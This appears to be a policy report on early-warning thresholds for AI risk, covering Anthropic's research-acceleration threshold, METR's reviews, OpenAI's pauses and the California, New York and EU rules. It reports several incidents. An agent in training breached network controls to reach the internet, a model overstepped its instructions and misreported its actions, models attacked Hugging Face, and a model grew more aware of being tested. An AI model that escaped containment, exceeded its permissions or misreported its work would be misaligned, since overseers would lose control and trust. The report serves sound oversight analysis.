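Better calibration would not fix some problems with compute-at-risk. It measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous together, their scores would stay the same, and compute-at-risk would miss the kind of industry-wide change it is meant to detect. The tests of AI agents might catch that change, but then the warning would come from the tests rather than from compute-at-risk. The measure also depends heavily on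 training compute. A model trained with 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would score only 2.1 × 10^25 even with the upper values in the example. Adjusting for efficiency could raise that score, but the adjustment is itself an uncertain estimate.

Relaxing safeguards in calm periods is also harder to justify than it is for banks, because excess debt eventually shrinks after a credit boom, while dangerous models remain when AI progress slows. Mehta supports relaxing them partly because rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. A better reason, based on the trigger formula, is that slower progress leaves more time to respond, so the trigger can safely be higher. In the example, it rises from 16.5 to 41 hours if the doubling time returns to seven months. This justifies relaxing safeguards meant to provide time to respond,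 but not those that contain a danger already present.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. AI capability has no balance sheet for auditors to check, and no market continuously prices a developer's risk. A central bank can lend money in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned system that has spread. The ratios and tiers could therefore give false assurance, and this danger would be greatest if a government adopted the illustrative numbers because no others were available.

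### Automatic triggers and judgement

Automatic triggers make a developer's promise to stop a release more believable. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer already has customers waiting. The developer then has to argue for an exception to the rule, whereas if there were no rule, anyone who wanted to stop the release would have to argue for stopping it.

Companies mostly avoid firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework got 34% and the median was 18%. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Outsiders therefore can't predict what a company will do or check whether it has kept its word, though such wording is understandable while the science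 is unsettled, and a company may behave better than its framework requires. Zvi finds the large developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but thinks that relying on overall judgement works only in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" without one.

Automatic rules continue to apply after they stop making sense. For example, the perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Automatic rules also give developers a reason to stay just below the threshold. If strict duties begin at 16.5 hours, a developer has a reason to test its model with poor tools and report 16 hours. Mehta adds that developers might race to cross a threshold before stricter rules arrive, or hide their progress. Gradual requirements like the bank buffer's reduce these incentives, because developers gain less from being just below a threshold.

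Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore warnings. In the earlier example, the low trigger flags 98% of dangerous models. But if officials get so used to false alarms that they act on only 80% of warnings, they will catch 78% of the dangerous models, fewer than if they used the middle trigger and acted on every warning.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, give another reason to be wary of automatic triggers. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional exams and achieved top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them. This is partly true, but nobody had attached a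 rule to passing the bar exam, so that example is weak evidence of what happens when AI reaches a threshold that does have a rule attached.

Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems having substantially automated more than half of AI research. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August 2026 but took part in most of the rest, so whether the company had passed the halfway mark depends on what "substantially automated" means. Officials can hold the review and argue about the definition there if the trigger only leads to a fresh look at the plans, but a company would have enough at stake to sue over the definition if the trigger halted its research.

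This suggests that any alarm should automatically trigger the less burdensome responses, such as extra tests, a short delay or a reassessment, and that officials should use judgement only for the more burdensome ones. A more burdensome measure could take effect after, say, 30 days unless a named official published reasons for stopping it. That is stricter than the guided discretion used for bank buffers, under which regulators could leave the buffer at zero year after year, but it still lets the official stop the measure when the alarm is wrong.

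The right signal also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what models have shown they can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Support for research and training should continue steadily whatever the forecasts, since laboratories and skilled people take years to build up and are hard to replace. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages. A single "AI emergency" trigger would mistime at least one of these policies. A trigger based on unemployment would come far too late for biosecurity, while one based on a virology test might start paying for retraining before anyone had lost a job.

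Even policies that can wait for economic evidence need preparation. Sarma and colleagues warn that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administrative work, and that AI could displace workers suddenly. If a government waits for job losses before designing such a programme, *R* in the trigger formula is several years. If it designs the programme first and ties the start of payments to job figures, *R* could fall to a few weeks.

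## What AI companies have done when a warning threshold was reached

Since 2023, AI companies have been promising to act when they reach a warning threshold, and in 2026 some had to decide whether they had reached one. Most of these promises are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank.

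### If-then commitments

If a model gains the named capability before the promised mitigations are ready, the developer has to delay the model's release or, if necessary, its development.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone building a weapon of mass destruction. The tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to get its weights. It needs both protections because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that can't provide both should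 not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when there are signs that the tripwire is close.

People can support such a commitment without agreeing on how soon AI will become dangerous. A sceptic can sign knowing that the promise will require almost nothing if the capability never arrives. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes for regulation and show developers which safeguards they needed, and by when. By mid-2024, sixteen companies had said they would write such frameworks.

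He acknowledged that the commitment works only if the developer defines the tripwire well and keeps its word, and that whether it is worth making depends on details such as which weapons count. At the time, users could also get models to ignore nearly any restriction, and he saw no guarantee that researchers would solve this by a particular date. That seems the most serious problem, because if a capability arrives before its safeguard exists, the commitment becomes a promise to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own implied promise to stop.

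### When Anthropic looks again

An if-then commitment also needs a rule about when to check whether its condition has been met. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set an interval of three months between checks. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had once finished its tests three days late. Testing so often had made staff test less thoroughly, and the company said it was extending the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

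From October 2024, Anthropic combined a trigger with a time limit. It would carry out a full assessment once a model's "effective compute", which counts both computing power and more efficient methods, had grown fourfold, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated. It used calendar time for the other improvements because it had no way to measure them. Its safety officer could also order an assessment at any time. If the company couldn't show after an assessment that a model was well below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

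This rule could adapt automatically to the pace of progress. In an example from a later version of the policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, fourfold growth would take about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, the compute trigger would bring the assessment forward to 3.8 months.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead published Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and its most worrying internal ones. Under section 3.1 of the current policy, which dates from July, Anthropic must also analyse a single model earlier in two situations:

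- it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public
- it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analysed in public, in which case it has 30 days

This is close to what the air-pollution reviews suggested, with a fixed date as the longest permitted gap and triggers for acting sooner. But the triggers are now vaguer. Anthropic could calculate whether effective compute had grown fourfold, whereas "significantly" is a matter of judgement, and the 30 days begin when the company reaches that judgement, not when the model gains the ability. A Risk Report may also be based on information up to 30 days old when it is published. If no trigger fires, the latest report can therefore be seven months out of date by the time the next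 one appears. At the recent pace, the length of task that models can complete grows about fourfold in that time.

### A threshold for research that speeds itself up

The Anthropic threshold that mattered most in 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company rewrote it repeatedly:

| Date of policy | What would count |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or, at a higher level, dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
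| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that progress means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Progress itself has to speed up, so it isn't enough for AI to make up for a slowdown elsewhere |

Under the July version, a company whose models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, would have crossed the threshold. So would one that saw "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

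- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help
- it is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power
- if the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more

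Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, a company that normally improves ninefold a year would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Two phrases in the definition make the warning come earlier. Anthropic can act on what it expects, before the results are in, and it needs only a plausible link to automation, not a proven one. The July revision can delay the warning. Suppose that researchers run out of easy ideas and the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI doubles it back to where it was. The company hasn't crossed the threshold, even though half its progress now depends on AI. Anthropic made the change because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that improve their successors even faster. That reason is reasonable, but the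 company adopted the change on 8 July, a week before the date its next Risk Report would cover. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On reaching the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
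- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining how they work inside
- become better at getting round its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find weaknesses
- report on all of this, with a review by at least one independent outside organisation

These measures are useful, but none requires the company to slow down. The most demanding protections are only recommendations for the whole industry. They include being able to show that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

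### Right answer, weak evidence

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below even the older, lower threshold. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that its assessments were becoming more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March and thought it mostly presented the evidence clearly.

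METR was much more critical of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on the small staff survey of how useful the model was. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and its own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey of 16 people because each answer is worth about six percentage points. And the company had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, although partial automation might already accelerate it dangerously.

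If METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It changed its mind because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. This later evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but relying on it is an odd way to run an early warning system, because it came from letting people use the model and Anthropic could have obtained it too late if the model had been dangerous.

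On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and based on examples that aren't public, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

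A safety case can legitimately rest on a model's limited capability, and Anthropic says in its policy that it expects early cases to take this form. Such a case stops being valid as models improve, and nobody can be sure when. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the case might become invalid without anyone noticing.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most thorough investigation, METR studied how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.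 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and that it described its access as "unprecedented".

METR's central finding, that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled, rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Someone looking only at public models would have had much less reason to think that progress had sped up.

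The result depends a good deal on the method of calculation. Other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and a comparison that included every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it lasted. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If they were even roughly right, a twelvefold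 gain in productivity had produced only a twofold gain in progress, which is why Anthropic's definition separates the two. But they may well have been wrong, since METR had criticised such self-reports in May.

The public can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR said it could still state its main conclusions. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than silent editing because readers at least know where they have to take METR's word. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the disagreement either.

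### How close is close enough?

In its public August report, Anthropic said its research had sped up by less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it acknowledged that the overall speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

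METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, the same day as its main study. METR agreed with the August report that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

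A difference of 0.03 can't matter much to anyone's safety, and the measurement is far too rough to detect it. The October estimate had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two. The threshold would have counted as reached under a rule that used the upper end of the interval, as Mehta's bank-style proposal does, but not under one that waited for the lower end to pass two. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which end to use. It does suggest that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter versions of the same measures, may be sensible, and these would have made the exact position of the main threshold less important.

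The review also came late. METR published its verdict 113 days after the date the August report covered, slightly more than one doubling time at the recent pace. By then, Anthropic had trained three stronger models, so whether the July models had crossed the threshold was mostly a historical question.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, compared the new study's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and wasn't surprised, since people inside the companies had been warning of this for some time. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit an obstacle.

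### Anthropic's own answer

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the study by promising that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy, as ETV Bharat reports. The answer came five days later in a document meant for investors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of its prospectus:

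| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had assessed that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The two judgements are consistent because the assessment covered only that model, while the decision concerned the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

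Acting on expectations was the right choice, as Zinner's title hints, because test scores are lagging indicators. They show that research has sped up only after the company has done that research, when it is too late for a decision to govern it. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a test result. The material Anthropic had removed from METR's study included forecasts for future models, and the prospectus left out which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. The public therefore does not know the evidence that mattered most to Anthropic's answer.

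It is also a little awkward that the news appeared in a prospectus. A company has a strong reason to be frank with investors, because they can sue if it misleads them. People worried about safety were lucky that their interests overlapped with shareholders'. In a year without a prospectus, they might have had to wait for the next Risk Report.

The decision should also have made Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay relevant, but neither seems likely to bind it. One depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, which it could hardly claim when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level on Epoch AI's index within days. The other depends on strong evidence that every competitor can show it has contained catastrophic risk, and nobody has that evidence. Mandatory outside review is also uncertain, because it depends on a Risk Report covering a particular model that has crossed the threshold, and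 Anthropic has not named such a model.

### The delays of November

On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would slow down. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't far enough along. Staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

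Neither delay was on the list of measures attached to the threshold. Amodei described the postponement as proactive and denied that any safety incident had prompted it. The timing strongly suggests that METR's findings and the company's own decision played a part, but a measure that a company chooses after a warning is weaker than one it promised beforehand, because it may choose differently next time.

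Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart. If work on each model had to wait for help from the previous one, a 14-day pause would lengthen the cycle from six weeks to eight and slow progress by a quarter. The real effect is probably smaller, since staff can keep using the older model during the pause. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would slow progress by about 60 to 70%. The six-week postponement equals 0.4 doublings at the recent pace, and the company probably needed it, given the 18,000 repairs.

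In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so careful companies can make it small. He also defends staying in the race, arguing that a leading company can set an example that others feel pressure to follow. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this pressure exists and that Anthropic sometimes gives up money to do the right thing. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company encourages everyone else to race by racing towards superintelligence itself. If he is right about the standards, it is not very reassuring that rivals copy them. Still, a 14-day wait is easy for competitors to copy, and it would slow all of them without putting any one at a disadvantage.

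### OpenAI stops a training run

OpenAI's largest stop of 2026 began with an incident on 20 September. An agent in training that should have had no access to the live internet found a gap in the company's network controls and used it to ask a public chatbot for help with a search task. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

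OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes its explanation. The company's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the network barrier failed. OpenAI would end the pause when it had met two conditions, instead of on a set date. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system again to look for others. It tightened the network controls and permanently stopped training that model, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

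This response was well designed because the signal was specific and indisputable, and the remedy matched the fault. Its weakest part was the time between the alarm and the stop. More than 90% of the delay came after the monitor had detected the problem, so a faster monitor would have saved little time, while an automatic stop could have saved hours. A delay of two and a half hours is harmless when an agent is asking a chatbot for the capital of France, but it might not be when an agent is attacking another company.

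The September incident was also a repeat. OpenAI had upgraded its security after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades were insufficient, which is a reason to doubt the second repair too. OpenAI took five days to disclose the September incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, and said it was putting the most severe first.

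On 28 September, just after the wider pause was announced, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't always report truthfully what it had done. According to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off to reporters. OpenAI wanted a model that would keep going when a task got difficult, but some of that persistence made it willing to overstep its instructions.

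Outside tests gave similar but inconclusive evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. It stressed that the attacks were simulated and involved no real systems. Such tests can show that a model misbehaves in a realistic exercise and that this tendency has grown from one model to the next, but not how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, or whether a model that behaves well does so only because it recognised that it was being tested.

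The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the next version, appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. GPT-6.2 was the first model OpenAI had released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own framework, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's rules allowed the release because the High level requires safeguards rather than a halt, and the company added extra ones. The card also reported that the model was more aware of being tested. Its good behaviour in the new tests is therefore somewhat less convincing than the same behaviour would have been from GPT-6.1, and it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement is real.

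### What the warnings changed

| Warning | What the company did | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher | Published a sabotage risk report | Information |
| Anthropic expected its rate of progress to have doubled | Told investors and promised more reports, then announced delays that it called proactive | Information, and perhaps timing |
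| An OpenAI agent reached the internet | Stopped the run, paused other work, tightened controls and abandoned the model | Safeguards and timing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions | Cancelled the release and launched GPT-6.2 seven weeks later | Timing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for self-improvement | Released it with extra safeguards | Safeguards |

Companies responded most firmly after something had gone wrong. When a barrier breaks, the failure is clear, and the engineers who find it usually know what to repair. Reaching a capability threshold tends to start an argument about definitions, and the step it seems to call for, slowing down, is the hardest one for a company to take while its rivals carry on. The collective action problem Anthropic describes is a fair explanation of this, but it also means that a voluntary threshold is least likely to hold when the danger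 is greatest.

Capability thresholds may have done more good before companies reached them than after. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company met its goal of outdoing the bug bounty programme, almost three months ahead of schedule and five weeks before it decided that it had crossed the research threshold. The comparison covered only its safeguards against biological weapons, so the wider goal may need more work. Anthropic's strongest existing protections against weapons misuse also began as a list of what a future model would require, and its current policy promises to maintain or improve them. The company might have done all this anyway, but a published goal with a date at least makes it embarrassing to do nothing.

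OpenAI's pause suggests that companies could more often treat a failed safety assumption as a trigger. Every safety case rests on assumptions, such as that a model can't reach the internet, that a monitor catches most bad actions, or that a model is too weak to sabotage research. A developer could list these assumptions in advance and promise that if one fails, it will immediately stop any activity that depends on it. At Anthropic, the assumption to watch is that its models aren't capable enough to do serious damage, since METR's October review shows that the argument for their safety rests mainly on this.

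## How laws in California, New York and the EU combine dates and triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own thresholds and can rewrite them. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since made parts of this approach compulsory for the largest developers. Each regime has some duties that are due on set dates and others that are triggered by events. The regimes differ most in what a developer can be required to do after a trigger.

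### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It adopts key elements of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

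California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, and its criteria for updating the framework. The state doesn't prescribe any threshold, but a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 therefore gives voluntary if-then commitments some legal force.

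As a side effect, SB 53 gives a company's lawyers another reason to prefer the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, because a firm promise can now lead to a fine and a vague one hardly can.

Some of the duties recur at set intervals. The developer has to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

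Events trigger other duties. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

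California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other incidents count only if they cause catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet and asked a chatbot for help. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the near miss to California.

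SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. An obvious subject for the first report is the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, so SB 53 does not require the company to publish risk assessments for them, although it does so anyway.

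The department can only advise. If the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed the law.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She had objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including the compute threshold, the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for publishing a change.

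New York is stricter than California about reporting incidents. It uses the same narrow definition of an incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever is earlier. A developer therefore can't gain time by investigating slowly. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

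New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. A developer needs this office's agreement to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. Each repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. The office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. From 2028, it must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

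The duty that best combines a date with triggers covers the least important document, New York's disclosure statement, which lists names, addresses, major shareholders and people to contact. Every large developer has to file one and renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. New York requires only a yearly review of the safety framework. Under the same "whichever occurs earlier" rule, certain events would also have required a review before the year was up.

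A bill from New York state senator Andrew Gounardes, *S. 10373* (2026), would go further by having an outside organisation check every year whether each developer had kept to its framework. The state would also review the rules for these checks every year, taking into account any gaps found and new scientific understanding of catastrophic risk.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will.

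The Act leaves most of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter on safety and security. Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

A developer that signs must run light tests at "trigger points" during a model's development and use. It chooses these points itself and justifies them in its framework. They might depend on elapsed time, training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what tools it has. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. Every model also needs a full assessment before it goes on the market.

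The Code requires much more of the framework than the American laws do. For the main dangers, the developer has to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It has to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It also has to set its limits below the danger level, with a safety margin that allows for weak tests, failing safeguards and improvements after the assessment.

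A developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must first reduce it, if necessary by restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. Neither California's law nor New York's has such a rule.

The developer explains its judgement in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and the developer must update it if one of them occurs. This rule comes close to treating a failed safety assumption as a trigger, as OpenAI did when it paused its training in September. The Code's other examples of grounds for an update include new tools, better tests, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model". An accident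 at one company can therefore oblige its rivals to reassess their own models if they learn of it.

Fixed dates limit how long a failure of these triggers can last. A developer has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, a more capable model is less than a month from release, or the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe. It has to assess the framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate or that the developer isn't following it. The assessment has to consider both what the developer has done so far and how it expects to develop its models over the next 12 months.

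The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must also report when it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. The cybersecurity category covers some attacks that the laws in California and New York do not. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Under the definition the two states share, an attack with no injuries and limited damage would not have been reportable unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

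### An alert from outside the company

Most triggers in these laws depend on a developer noticing and reporting a problem. The EU also lets independent experts warn regulators. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 people, who must have no conflicts of interest with AI developers. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk.

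A qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel must give facts and reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

After an alert, the Commission may request documents, evaluate the model, require mitigations, or classify the model as posing systemic risk, which brings additional duties. The alert gives officials grounds for a reassessment but doesn't require them to take any of these steps.

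The panel may never have used the power. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work so far and mentions no alert. Since a special meeting on 9 October, the panel has helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent losses of control. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

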